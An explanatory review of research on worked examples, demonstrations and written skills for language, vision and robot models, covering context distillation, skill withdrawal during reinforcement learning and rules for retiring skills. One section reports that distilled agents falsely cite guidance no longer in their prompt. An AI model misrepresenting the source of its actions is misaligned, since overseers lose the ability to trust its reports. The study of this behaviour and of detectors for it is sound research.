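Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, found that examples often help reasoning models a great deal. They tested seven models on six sets of mathematics problems, with no help, with the phrase "Let's think step by step", and with five worked examples. The last two improved accuracy in 72 per cent of cases. The table shows some of the results as percentages of questions answered correctly. MATH and AMC are sets of school competition problems.

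| Model and test | No help | Phrase only | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B on GSM8K | 35.7 | 69.6 | 81.1 |
| R1-32B on MATH | 42.3 | 75.6 | 79.0 |
| R1-32B on AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 43.3 |
| R1-7B on AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| R1-8B on AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 3.3 | 23.3 |
| R1-8B on AMC 2023 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 50.0 |

The scores without examples are surprisingly low. R1-7B is the same model as R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which scored 42 per cent without examples on the following year's AIME. The two exams had different questions, but that is unlikely to explain a 35-point gap.

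The models' working suggests another reason. R1-32B stopped to reconsider ("Wait, ...") an average of 414 times per AIME question without help, but fewer than three times with examples. It seems that the model was getting stuck in loops and that the examples' short solutions stopped this. Ge and colleagues also see this as a major benefit, and think the models had overfitted to reflection in training. In the first two rows, the phrase alone produced most of the improvement, although it contains no mathematics.

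On the two hardest tests, R1-8B had by far the best scores without examples, and adding examples lowered its accuracy. This fits what Wang, Liang and colleagues found. The study is good evidence that examples can help a reasoning model that is performing badly, but weak evidence that the model lacks the mathematical methods the examples show.

### Beginners and advanced pupils

Education researchers have found a similar pattern in people. Worked examples help beginners, but pupils who already know the subject often learn more by solving problems themselves. Kalyuga, Sweller and their colleagues called this the expertise reversal effect. In a 2001 study of trade apprentices, worked examples were better than problem-solving at first, but lost this advantage as the apprentices gained experience.

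*A Cornerstone of Adaptivity* (Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 60 experiments, with nearly 6,000 learners, on worked examples and other kinds of guidance. Learners with little prior knowledge learned more when they got more guidance, by about 0.5 standard deviations, which means that the average beginner with more guidance outscored about 69 per cent of beginners with less. Learners with a lot of prior knowledge did better with less guidance, by about 0.4 standard deviations.

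The usual explanation is that working memory is limited. A beginner without an example has to search for a method, which leaves little capacity for learning it. An advanced pupil already has a method, so following someone else's solution as well uses up capacity without helping.

Cheng and colleagues' results look much like this, since examples helped old and weak models but not strong ones. But pupils in these experiments usually study the examples first and then take a test without them. The closest equivalent to that for a model is fine-tuning on worked examples, whereas a model with an example in its prompt is more like a pupil in an open-book exam. The causes may also differ, because the models that Wang, Liang and colleagues studied seem to have copied the wrong things from the examples, which can happen without a shortage of memory. So the resemblance isn't good evidence that models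 learn as pupils do.

### Pictures that contradict what a model expects

Examples can still help a strong model when its training biases it toward a wrong answer. A vision-language model (one that takes both pictures and text) may say that a peacock pictured with three legs has "2" visible legs, because peacocks normally have two. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this kind of learned expectation a training prior. They wanted to know whether the model can't count the legs or can count them but relies on the prior instead.

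The researchers made pictures for five tasks, such as counting an animal's legs or naming the shape of a road sign. The usual answer was correct for 650 pictures and wrong for 510. Each example in the prompt showed a picture, a question and the correct answer, but not the steps to reach it. The researchers balanced the answers in the examples as far as possible, so that a model couldn't improve just by favouring the most common one.

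With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL with 235 billion weights, improved by 27.2 points on the misleading pictures but by only 2.9 on the ordinary ones. A version with 32 billion weights gained 15.1 points on the misleading pictures and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. These differences suggest that the two models learned more from the examples than the answer format, which should have helped equally with both kinds of picture. Models with four and eight billion weights improved less, and shuffling the answers in their examples hardly affected their performance. Like some of the chat models, they apparently made little use of the examples' content.

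With examples in the prompt, the models attended less to the parts of the picture they represented as "peacock" and more to those they represented as legs. In a second test, without examples, hiding the parts associated with the expected answer raised Qwen3-VL 32B's counting accuracy by 14.2 points. On all five tasks, this helped more than hiding the same number of parts at random. The second test is stronger evidence because it changed what the model could use.

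These results suggest that the models could already get the right answer from the picture, and that the examples led them to rely on it. When the models' ability was weak, examples didn't reliably help. The researchers tested this with pictures of 8 to 16 simple shapes, with no animals to mislead the model. Examples raised accuracy for some numbers of shapes and lowered it for others, including 10 and 15.

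A large gain from worked examples doesn't always mean that a model lacks the ability being tested. A useful further comparison would replace the 16 examples with a written warning that some of the pictures are unusual. If the warning worked as well as the examples, the model would have needed only a clearer question.

### Giving a robot the wrong demonstration

A demonstration can show a robot which task to do as well as how to do it. *StellaVLA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company StellarEdge AI, describes a system that receives one demonstration along with its written instruction and camera images. Software first converts the demonstration into a plan with subgoals, descriptions of movements and a few pictures. The researchers tested the same trained system with the correct demonstration, with none, and with one from a different task. The table gives its success rates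 on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The "Goal" tasks use similar objects and scenes but require different outcomes.

| Demonstration | All tasks | Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| None | 62.4% | 24.8% |
| From another task | 44.9% | 0.0% |

The wrong demonstration is a useful control because a system that ignored the content of demonstrations would do no worse with a wrong one than with none. This system did much worse, and it never succeeded on the Goal tasks even though its written instruction was correct.

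These tasks can be learned well from the training data alone. A matched system, trained on the same data without demonstrations in its input, succeeded 96.6 per cent of the time. The system that trained with demonstrations came to depend on them, and its success rate fell 36 points without one. Xu and colleagues never left the demonstration out in training when one of the same task was always available, as seems to have been the case on LIBERO. An empty slot was therefore unfamiliar to the system, which may account for part of the drop.

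The matched system also lacked training to describe the robot's movements in words. Xu and colleagues trained a version with demonstrations but without this training, which allows a cleaner comparison. Demonstrations added little on the familiar scenes of LIBERO, where this version scored 97.6 per cent, one point more than the matched system. They added much more on LIBERO-Plus, which changes such things as the camera angle, lighting and layout, with a score of 86.9 per cent against 75.0. These are a company's own results from simulation.

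### Reading a human video at the right moment

A human video is harder to use, because a person's hands differ from a robot's gripper and the two work at different speeds. *JEPA-ICL* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates what remains of the current part of the task, finds the moment in the video when the person had the same amount left to do, and uses what the person did next as guidance.

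To test whether this matching matters, the researchers kept the trained system fixed and changed only how it used the video. The table shows success rates in a simulated test called the Imitator Game, calculated from the differences they report. The system first trained on ten robot demonstrations of each new task.

| Use of the human video | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 72.0% | 72.5% |
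| Frames in shuffled order | 68.0% | 69.5% |
| Moment chosen by visual similarity | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Moment chosen by remaining progress | 80.0% | 79.0% |

The shuffled video contained the same frames as the original, but the robot did worse with it than with no video. The benefit therefore depended on finding the right moment in the video. Someone who had tested only the shuffled version might have concluded that the robot couldn't benefit from human videos. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

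Dai and colleagues also tested a real two-armed robot on assembling gears. It trained on 100 demonstrations at one table, then worked at another with different lighting and background. It succeeded in 12 of 20 trials without a further demonstration, in 13 with one from the first table and in 16 with one from the second. The robot had probably learned the task already, so another demonstration from the first table added little information, while one from the second included the new surroundings. With 20 trials each, however, even the difference between 12 and 16 could easily be due to chance.

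Training with demonstrations might also improve a robot that no longer has them when it acts. To separate this from the benefit of reading one at test time, Dai and colleagues compared three results on LIBERO-Plus, this time with robot demonstrations:

| Training | Demonstration at test time | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Without demonstrations | No | 73.2% |
| With demonstrations | No | 74.0% |
| With demonstrations | Yes | 75.2% |

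The last two rows use the same weights, so the difference of 1.2 points comes from reading the demonstration. This system relies on demonstrations far less than StellaVLA does, probably because Dai and colleagues left them out of some of its training examples. LIBERO-Plus is a different test from the one on which StellaVLA lost 36 points, but the contrast suggests that how much a demonstration helps depends heavily on how often demonstrations were missing in training.

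The 0.8-point difference between the first two rows is a better indication of what the system had internalised. But the system in the second row also had 40,000 training updates, compared with 30,000 for the first. Giving the first system 10,000 more updates without demonstrations would show whether the demonstrations or the extra training made the difference.

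## Human hints and written skills moved from the prompt into the weights

Dai and colleagues' robot may have internalised something from its training demonstrations, but only as a side effect. Other researchers deliberately train a model to stop needing help in its prompt, partly because a model has to process its whole prompt each time it acts, and advice meant for other tasks can distract it.

### Context distillation step by step

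The most direct method is context distillation. Researchers usually trace it to *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022), although Anthropic had already used the idea in a 2021 paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. It has three steps:

1. Run the model with the help in its prompt, and keep what it writes.
2. Delete the help from the prompt, but leave the model's output unchanged.
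3. Train the model to produce that output from the shorter prompt.

The teacher is the model with a hint or written skill in its prompt, and the student is the same model without it. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained Llama 2-Chat this way. Meta had the model write answers with a safety instruction in its prompt, then trained it on those answers without the instruction.

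The help can be a hint, a procedure or a full solution. Nobody has to demonstrate the task, because the model uses the help to generate its own examples. But if a hint doesn't change what the teacher does, the student has nothing to learn from it, and if it leads the teacher into a mistake, the student learns the mistake.

*Memento No More* (Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A user asks an AI agent which institutions took part in a study, and the agent writes a short program to collect them from the list of authors. Several authors may work at the same place. With the hint "Remember to remove duplicate institutions", the agent stores the institutions in a set, which keeps one copy of each. Without the hint, it uses an ordinary list and reports duplicates.

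Suppose the agent chooses the set with a probability of 0.9 when it has the hint and 0.3 when it doesn't, and otherwise chooses the list. As in ordinary distillation, Alakuijala and colleagues train the student to match the teacher's probabilities. For each token, training reduces the sum, over all the options, of

p × ln(p / q)

where p is the option's probability with the hint and q is its probability without. In the example, this is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. If training raises the student's probability of choosing the set to 0.8, the sum falls to about 0.04. It reaches zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

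### Coaching an agent through its mistakes

Alakuijala and colleagues compare an agent that relies on a long prompt to a person with amnesia who lives by handwritten notes. Their alternative is for a person to coach the agent over several rounds. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, the same family of model as Centaur, and coached it as follows:

1. People write initial hints, which include documentation for the agent's tools, advice on good practice and examples of how to use each tool. The agent attempts training tasks with the relevant hints in its prompt, and context distillation trains it to act the same way without them.
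2. The trained agent attempts the tasks again without hints. People read the failed attempts, describe each kind of mistake and write a hint to correct it.
3. A language model searches the agent's attempts for every step with one of these mistakes. The matching hint goes into the prompt at that step only, and the agent produces a better action.
4. Context distillation trains the agent to take the better action without the hint. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

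The method resembles DAgger, as the researchers point out, but a person writes one hint for each kind of mistake instead of supplying the right action for every situation. The model applies that hint wherever the mistake occurs.

The researchers tested the agent on two sets of tasks. ToolQA questions require looking things up in databases on subjects such as flights, businesses and scientific papers. The researchers used 1,076 questions built from 100 templates, such as how many extra minutes a given flight took on a given date. OfficeBench tasks involve email, calendars, spreadsheets and documents, and the researchers used 286 of them. The table shows the percentage of test tasks that each agent got wrong.

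| Agent | Hints in the prompt | ToolQA | ToolQA, new templates | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | Relevant ones only | 3.1 | – | 10.9 |
| Llama, untrained | All | 11.6 | 25.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o | All | 7.2 | 12.9 | 10.1 |
| Coached, round 1 | None | 8.2 | 20.3 | 17.2 |
| Coached, round 2 | None | 4.3 | 14.2 | 12.7 |
| Coached, round 3 | None | 2.1 | 13.6 | 9.7 |

The untrained model did much worse when its prompt contained the hints for every kind of task. The coached agent had no hints in its prompt, and it used about 7 per cent as much input text on ToolQA. In the second round on ToolQA, coaching with only 15 hints and 184 corrected steps cut errors by almost half. Over both later rounds, the researchers wrote 36 corrective hints for ToolQA and 24 for OfficeBench.

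In the main ToolQA test, every question came from a template that the agent had also met in training, with different names or dates. The researchers also held some templates out of training, which gives a better idea of how far the lessons extended, and the coached agent got 13.6 per cent of those questions wrong. Much of what it learned therefore seems to have been specific to familiar kinds of question, though it still made about half as many errors as the untrained model with all the hints. On OfficeBench, where every task is different, its lead over GPT-4o amounts to less than one test task.

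The coached agent ended up making fewer errors than the untrained model did with only the relevant hints in its prompt. But this doesn't compare the same help in the weights and in the prompt, because the untrained model's prompt included the initial hints but not the later corrections.

During training, the researchers dropped each section of the initial hints from the student's prompt 90 per cent of the time, rather than every time, so that the agent would keep paying attention to its prompt. Dropping each section only half the time raised errors on ToolQA after the first round from 8.2 to 13.6 per cent. This fits the contrast between StellaVLA and Dai and colleagues' robot, where the system that more often trained without help depended on it less.

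### Separating the hints from the practice

An agent that trains on its own work might improve even without hints, just from more practice at the task. Liu and colleagues tested for this with context distillation on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. They had Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion weights, attempt 1,920 training tasks with and without a written skill. It succeeded on 1,213 tasks with the skill and 773 without it. They then trained copies of the model on 773 successful attempts, made either with or without the skill, and tested every copy without it.

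| Training | Success without the skill |
|---|---|
| None | 39.4% |
| Attempts made without the skill | 54.7% |
| Attempts made with the skill, skill left in the training prompt | 71.5% |
| Attempts made with the skill, skill removed from the training prompt | 82.5% |

Training the model on successes it had produced without the skill raised its score by 15 points. Training it on successes produced with the skill raised its score by 43 points, even though the researchers removed the skill for training, as context distillation requires. This is strong evidence that the model learned something from the skill that it could use once the skill was gone. The researchers matched only the number of attempts, so some of the benefit may have come from the skill letting the model solve harder tasks, which then became training examples. Each result comes from one training run.

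### Withdrawing skills during reinforcement learning

In context distillation, the student copies what the teacher wrote, but a model trained by reinforcement learning can also discover methods that were not in its prompt. *SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) puts written skills in the prompt while the model practises for rewards, then gradually removes them. For ALFWorld, one skill is to find an object, clean it at the sink, then carry it to its destination and put it down. Another is to search every likely place once before returning to any.

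These skills may not strictly be human methods. The researchers took them from SkillRL, an earlier system, and describe skills in general as lessons extracted from records of past attempts. The procedure for removing a skill would be the same if a person had written it.

The skills come in files, each with its own group of validation tasks, which the researchers set aside to measure progress. Training then works like this:

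1. Start with every skill file in the prompt.
2. Every ten training steps, test the model on each file's group of tasks, with skills and without. The difference in accuracy is the file's "helpfulness".
3. Remove every file whose helpfulness is zero or less.
4. Rank the remaining files by helpfulness and keep only as many as the current budget allows.
5. Continue reinforcement learning with those files in the prompt, and go back to step 2.

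With N files and S stages of training, the budget at stage s is N × (S − s)/(S − 1), rounded up. ALFWorld has six files and three stages, so the budget is six, then three, then zero.

Suppose the budget is three and the files' helpfulness scores are 8, 5, 3, 1, 0 and −2 percentage points. The files at 0 and −2 are removed because the model does no better with them. The file at 1 still helps a little, but it is removed because only three can stay. In the last stage every file is removed, whether it helps or not. The removal of a skill therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has learned it.

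The helpfulness score also has problems. The published algorithm runs each group's tasks with all the active files and then with none, so a file can be kept because a different file helped with its tasks. Helpfulness also started low in training, rose, and later fell towards zero. Lu and colleagues explain the low start by saying that the model first had to learn how to use the skills. A score of zero can therefore mean that the model cannot use a skill yet or that it no longer needs it. *Beyond Gain* addresses this ambiguity in an audit of removal rules.

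#### Why two scores were not enough

After training, the version with three billion weights scored 87.9 per cent on ALFWorld without the written skills in its prompt and 86.3 per cent with them, so it evidently no longer needed them. But up to 180 steps of practice might have brought it to the same level even if it had never been given the skills.

AgentOCR, a similar system trained by reinforcement learning without skills, scored 78.2 per cent. A version of SKILL0 trained with a budget of zero throughout is an even closer comparison, and it scored 78.9. The skills therefore seem to account for about nine points. The table compares the zero-budget version with versions that used other budgets.

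| Skill budget at each stage | With skills | Without skills | Gain from skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0 | 86.3% | 87.9% | −1.6 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 85.9% | 72.6% | 13.3 |
| 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 70.3% | 71.1% | −0.8 |
| 0, 0, 0 | – | 78.9% | – |

Keeping the skills throughout training made the model dependent on them. Without them, it did worse than the model that had never had any. The five-stage schedule shows even more clearly why the gain from having skills is not enough to judge success. That model did about equally well with and without skills, just like the successful version, but it scored almost eight points below the model trained without skills.

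The five-stage result also fits poorly with the researchers' argument that removing skills gradually avoids sudden changes that would disrupt learning, because a more gradual removal did much worse. Another small change, checking helpfulness every 20 steps instead of every 10, reduced the score from 87.9 to 78.1 per cent. With one figure for each setting, it is hard to tell how much of this variation is due to chance.

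The results on other tasks were mixed. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, SKILL0 completed 66.4 per cent of tasks without skills, against 56.3 per cent for AgentOCR. On seven sets of search questions, its average score was 6.6 points higher than AgentOCR's, but most of that difference came from one set, Bamboogle, where it scored 63.7 per cent against 24.0. On the other six, its average advantage was about one point.

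Liu and colleagues got the opposite result on ALFWorld when they applied SKILL0 to the newer Qwen3.5-4B. The model scored 81.0 per cent with SKILL0 and 92.0 per cent with ordinary reinforcement learning without skills, which took less than a third of the training time. They had adapted the SKILL0 program to their own software and ran each method only once, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But their model was better at these tasks before training (39.4 per cent, against 17.6 for the one in SKILL0), so it may have needed less guidance and benefited less from the skills.

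### Watching the gap close

SKILL0 uses the difference between the two scores to decide which skills to remove, but not which actions to reinforce. *SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses it for both. It builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each task several times. Each attempt gets credit according to how far its reward is above or below the average for that group of attempts.

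Suppose the model makes four attempts with a skill, all of which succeed, and four without it, of which one succeeds. The average reward over all eight is 0.625, so every success gets a credit of 0.375, with or without the skill. But succeeding without the skill is harder and more useful, so SKILLC also compares each attempt with others made under the same condition. The single success without the skill is 0.75 above its group's average of 0.25, while the successes with the skill are no better than their own group's average. The method then shifts further credit towards the attempts without the skill, in proportion to the gap between the two groups, so the shift disappears as the gap closes. These figures leave out an adjustment for how much the rewards vary.

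Lin and colleagues trained a model with seven billion weights on ALFWorld for 180 steps and plotted its success with and without skills for each of the six kinds of task. With skills, it already succeeded 80 to 90 per cent of the time near the start when picking up an object, examining one under a lamp or cleaning one, and there was little gap between its success with and without them. It started below 50 per cent even with skills when heating or cooling an object, or placing two objects, and the gap was larger. The gap typically closed by steps 100 to 120 and stayed small.

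These curves come from a single run, and their timing is less informative than it looks. The researchers say that the data alone determined when skills were withdrawn, but SKILLC also has a preset limit on the number of skills, which falls from six to three to zero. Only two skills remained at step 100 and none at step 150. The limit may have affected when the gap closed.

The final scores, averaged over five runs, are better evidence. SKILLC succeeded on 90.6 per cent of ALFWorld tasks when given no skills at test time, against 77.6 per cent for GRPO trained without skills. When the researchers stopped comparing attempts with and without a skill in the same update, the score fell to 87.3 per cent. But in the same results, GiGPO, another reinforcement learning method, scored 90.8 per cent without using skills at all.

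The two groups also report different curves for SKILL0. In Lu and colleagues' curves, success without skills catches up towards the end of training, but in Lin and colleagues' run of the method, a substantial gap remains. The groups used models of different sizes, so the curves don't show which result is more typical.

### Citing instructions that are no longer there

A model with a written skill in its prompt often mentions the skill as it works. Liu and colleagues found that context distillation passes on this habit too, so trained agents refer to instructions they no longer have.

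One of their examples comes from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the agent works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The skill included an instruction to test the rule with a program called solve.py. With the skill in its prompt, the agent accurately wrote, "According to the task guidance, I need to create it." The attempt succeeded, so the researchers used it as a training example, but with the skill removed from the prompt. Training therefore rewarded the model for citing guidance that it could not see.

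Although the training examples were all successful attempts, 18 to 75 per cent of them, depending on the model and the task, contained at least one such reference. After full fine-tuning on these examples, agents cited missing guidance in 12 to 46 per cent of test runs, compared with at most 1.5 per cent before training. Some of those runs succeeded. In one, the agent correctly set out to find a desk lamp but attributed the idea to "the skills", although its prompt contained none.

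The count includes both false claims about the prompt and names that only the missing skill could have supplied, such as "Destination First Policy". If we count only explicit claims about guidance, the rate for Qwen3.5-9B falls from 33.9 to 5.1 per cent on ALFWorld, but only from 37.3 to 34.8 per cent on ARC. An agent that uses the name of a strategy may have learned the name along with the strategy, as a person might, which is less serious than claiming that the current instructions require it.

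Telling the teacher not to mention the skill made such references more common. In 1,000 ALFWorld tasks, the share of attempts containing them rose from 38.9 to 51.9 per cent, partly because the model began to cite the instruction itself.

#### Finding the sentences

Liu and colleagues used another language model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, to find the references. It read each attempt twice, and a third time if the first two readings disagreed. It flagged a sentence if the source had been in the prompt until the researchers removed the skill. People checked 260 of the flagged passages and agreed with 255. A different model then reread 1,245 test runs in which Kimi had found no references, and people confirmed that Kimi had missed references in five of them.

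This kind of audit is expensive. It would have cost about $1,200 for the 2,281 successful ARC attempts by the larger model, so the researchers used some audited examples to train a cheaper detector. It relies on two kinds of evidence:

- The detector measures how much likelier each word of a sentence is with the skill in the prompt than without it. If the model gives a word a probability of 0.5 with the skill and 0.05 without it, the difference in logarithms is about 2.3. The detector uses the average over the sentence and the highest average over any four consecutive tokens, which picks out short phrases such as "according to the skill".
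- A skill also makes perfectly good plans likelier, so the detector reads the model's internal activity to tell a plan from a reference. This part works like the probes in the chess experiments.

On ALFWorld and WebShop, the detector found 83 to 96 per cent of the sentences that the full audit had flagged, and 79 to 86 per cent of its selections were correct by that standard. It was less accurate on ARC, where only 54 per cent of its selections were correct for the smaller model. Searching for words such as "guide" and "instruction" worked less well in every case, because these words often refer to something that is in the prompt.

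#### Masking and rewriting

The researchers tried two ways of correcting the training examples. Masking leaves a selected sentence in the text but does not train the model to produce it. Rewriting has another model replace the sentence with one that makes sense without the skill. The table shows the percentage of test runs in which the model referred to missing guidance at least once.

| Model and task | No correction | Masking | Rewriting |
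|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, ALFWorld | 16.1 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, WebShop | 46.0 | 3.4 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ARC | 15.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 33.9 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, WebShop | 12.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ARC | 37.3 | 10.3 | 6.0 |

Masking cut the number of affected runs by 73 to 95 per cent. For the smaller model, it covered at most 1.2 per cent of the training text. Masking the same number of randomly chosen sentences on WebShop left the rate of affected runs at 49.4 per cent, so the improvement came from choosing the right sentences, not from training on less text. The agents completed about as many tasks as before, so they evidently didn't need to cite the skill to use what they had learned from it.

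Further reinforcement learning was a poor substitute for correcting the examples. After 60 more updates that rewarded only task completion, agents trained on uncorrected examples completed more tasks but still cited missing guidance at 69 to 86 per cent of the earlier rate. An agent could make these false references and still finish the task, so it lost no reward for them.

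## Why a zero gain does not show that a model has learned

SKILL0 withdraws a written skill once its gain falls to zero. This can happen because the model has learned what the skill teaches, or because it fails the task with or without the skill. In *Beyond Gain* (October 2026), Wang and colleagues used 1,251 skills and four open-weight models to measure how often removal rules fail to distinguish these cases.

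The researchers didn't train any of these models. They wanted to know which skills a public library could retire for a given model, meaning it would stop offering those skills to that model but keep them for others.

### Scoring a model with and without a skill

Wang and colleagues drew 3,000 skills at random from a public collection. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model, wrote a task for each skill and a hidden list of items to check in the result. Each task stated the goal but left out the knowledge the skill supplies. If the main model under test, Qwen3.6-27B, passed more than half of the list without the skill, DeepSeek wrote another task, and if that was also too easy, the researchers dropped the skill. They dropped 859 skills for this reason and another 708 because an agent could not have carried out the task as written.

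*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the format. One skill covers the current commands for Hugging Face, a site where people share models. The agent has to repair a script that uses the old commands. One item on the list is whether the repaired file exists, and another is whether the script checks the user's identity with the new command.

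An agent can produce a file without knowing anything the skill teaches, so Wang and colleagues would call that item generic. They count only "capability items", which require information that the skill states and that a competent engineer could not reliably supply otherwise. The unaided score U and the aided score A are then

U = (1/k) Σᵣ (1/|C|) Σ꜀ y⁰ᵣ꜀

A = (1/k) Σᵣ (1/|C|) Σ꜀ y¹ᵣ꜀

Here k is the number of runs, and |C| is the number of capability items. The value y is 1 if run r passes item c and 0 if it doesn't. Its superscript is 0 for runs without the skill and 1 for runs with it. Suppose a task has eight capability items, and three runs without the skill pass five, six and seven of them. U is the average of 0.625, 0.75 and 0.875, which is 0.75. If three runs with the skill pass eight, eight and seven, A is about 0.96, and the gain is 0.21.

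### Three states

Wang and colleagues call a score of 0.7 or more high and a score below 0.4 low. The table shows how they classify skills and how many fell into each state for Qwen3.6-27B. It covers the 844 skills that passed a "validity gate", a check that the task calls for the skill.

| State | With the skill (A) | Without it (U) | Skills | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The skill works | High | Low | 198 | Keep it |
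| Internalised | High | High | 271 | Retire it for this model |
| Uncovered | Low | Low | 73 | Keep it and flag it for repair |

Of the other 302 skills, 295 had at least one score between the two thresholds, and seven lowered the model's score from high to low.

A skill may be uncovered because its instructions are poor or because this model can't use them. For example, reasoning models copied some worked examples wrongly. Another model might still benefit from a skill that this one can't use.

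Other studies also contain many zero gains of both kinds. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 98 software engineering skills in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, using automatic tests of the finished code. In 2,711 of 3,920 pairs of runs, the agent got the same result with and without the skill. It passed every test in 1,313 of these pairs and failed at least one in the other 1,398. Some of those 1,398 were probably near misses, since the agents passed about 77 per cent of the tests on average.

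Zero gains can also come mostly from tasks that agents fail both with and without help. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 87 tasks from specialists and paired each with suitable skills, which raised the average pass rate across 18 systems from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues ran 83 SkillsBench tasks with skills that software had retrieved from a public collection instead. Agents failed with and without the skills in 77 per cent of pairs and succeeded both ways in only 6 per cent.

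When a score covers several tasks, a gain near zero can also hide large changes that cancel out. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, gave an agent 94 questions about financial documents. It answered 49 correctly with one set of skills and 48 without. The skills fixed 14 answers and spoiled 13. Of the other 67 questions, the agent got 35 right both times and 32 wrong both times. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such pairs, uses only the 27 answers that changed, so it doesn't distinguish questions the agent always got right from those it always got wrong.

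### Why a rule that reads only the gain must make mistakes

Of the 844 skills, 82 had U = 1 and A = 1, meaning the model passed every capability item in every run, both with and without the skill. Another 18 had U = 0 and A = 0, meaning it never passed an item. The gain is zero for all 100, so a rule based only on the gain must treat them the same way. Retiring them all would mark the 18 as learned, while keeping them all would keep 82 skills that the model doesn't seem to need.

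The first proposition in *Beyond Gain* extends this to any measure that is zero whenever A and U are equal. A rule based on such a measure gives the same result for every skill whose two scores match, whether both are high or both are low. Rescaling the gain doesn't fix this. Li and colleagues report a "normalised gain", (A − U)/(1 − U), which is the share of the possible improvement that a skill achieves. It is zero when both scores are 0.1 and when both are 0.9.

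The proposition also gives a minimum for the total loss from these mistakes. If wrongly retiring a skill causes a loss of R and wrongly keeping one causes a loss of K, the total over the 100 skills is at least the smaller of 18R and 82K, whatever the rule's setting. If a wrong retirement is four times as bad as a wrong retention, retiring all 100 skills is better than keeping them all, with a loss of 72K against 82K. If it is five times as bad, keeping them all is better, with a loss of 82K against 90K.

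More runs of the same task won't separate the two groups either. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of passing a task, with or without the skill, and the rule retires a skill when the two pass rates differ by less than 0.10. With three runs each way, the rates are that close only if the number of passes is equal, so the rule retires the skill about 59 per cent of the time. With 100 runs each way, it does so about 97 per cent of the time. Because the true difference is zero, estimating it more precisely makes the rule more likely to retire the skill by mistake.

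Wang and colleagues instead propose a "level rule", which retires a skill when U is at least 0.8. In the same example, this rule would make the mistake once in a thousand times with three runs, and practically never with 100. Their second proposition states that, in general, enough runs remove the level rule's errors on a given task, unless the true score lies exactly on the threshold, while a rule based on the gain still makes some errors however many runs there are.

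### What the rules removed

The audit's main rule comes from ASSAY, a system for improving skill libraries that Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Not All Skills Help*. ASSAY tests 12 random combinations of skills on each of 15 tasks and compares the success rate with each skill on and off. It removes a skill if the average difference is within 0.10 of zero. The audit applied this threshold to a single task per skill, with three runs with the skill on and three with it off.

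The table shows how many of the 271 internalised and 73 uncovered skills each rule retired.

| Rule for retiring a skill | Internalised | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Gain below zero | 29 | 9 |
| Gain of zero or less | 123 | 39 |
| Gain within 0.10 of zero | 166 | 42 |
| Gain within 0.10 of zero, and A at least 0.7 | 166 | 0 |
| U at least 0.8 (level rule) | 209 | 0 |

The ASSAY threshold removed 42 of the 73 uncovered skills, or 57.5 per cent. When Wang and colleagues repeated the audit for the other three models, the figure was between 59 and 65 per cent. The percentage depends on the cut-off for a low score, ranging from 68 per cent at 0.3 to 36 per cent at 0.7. None of the rules removed a skill that works.

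The single-task audit leaves out a step in ASSAY. Before removing any skills, ASSAY rewrites those that help on some tasks and hurt on others, so that each version applies only where it helps. Wang and colleagues argue that this wouldn't prevent the removal of an uncovered skill, because a task that the agent always fails adds nothing to the variation that triggers a rewrite. Still, the 57.5 per cent applies to a simplified version of the rule. ASSAY is meant to raise an agent's score, and it did so for all seven models that Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested.

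The definitions guarantee the level rule's zero in the last column, because an uncovered skill has a U below 0.4 and the rule retires a skill only if its U is at least 0.8. Wang and colleagues therefore used one task to decide whether to retire a skill and another to determine whether it was uncovered, for 124 skills with two tasks each. In the 29 decisions about skills that were uncovered on the other task, the ASSAY threshold retired 13 (45 per cent) and the level rule retired four (14 per cent). This is fair evidence that the level rule makes fewer such mistakes, but with so few decisions the size of the advantage is uncertain. The interval for the difference runs from 7 to 52 percentage points.

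### Adding a floor to the aided score

Also requiring A to be at least 0.7 largely fixes the gain rule. The rule then retires only skills with which the model does well, and because the gain must be small, U can't be much lower than A. With this floor, the rule retired two of the 29 skills in the cross-task check (7 per cent), fewer than the level rule did. Shaposhnikov and colleagues had already suggested a similar rule, which removes a skill when the agent solves the task with and without it and the difference is negligible. So the audit is strong evidence against using the gain alone, but not against using it together with a score.

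The two better rules still disagree about skills that a model can manage without but that still help. The level rule retired 49 internalised skills that the gain rule with a floor kept, and 39 of these still raised the model's score by at least 0.1. Suppose a model scores 0.8 alone and 0.95 with a skill. Someone who wants the best results should keep the skill, even though the score of 0.8 is good evidence that the model can manage without it.

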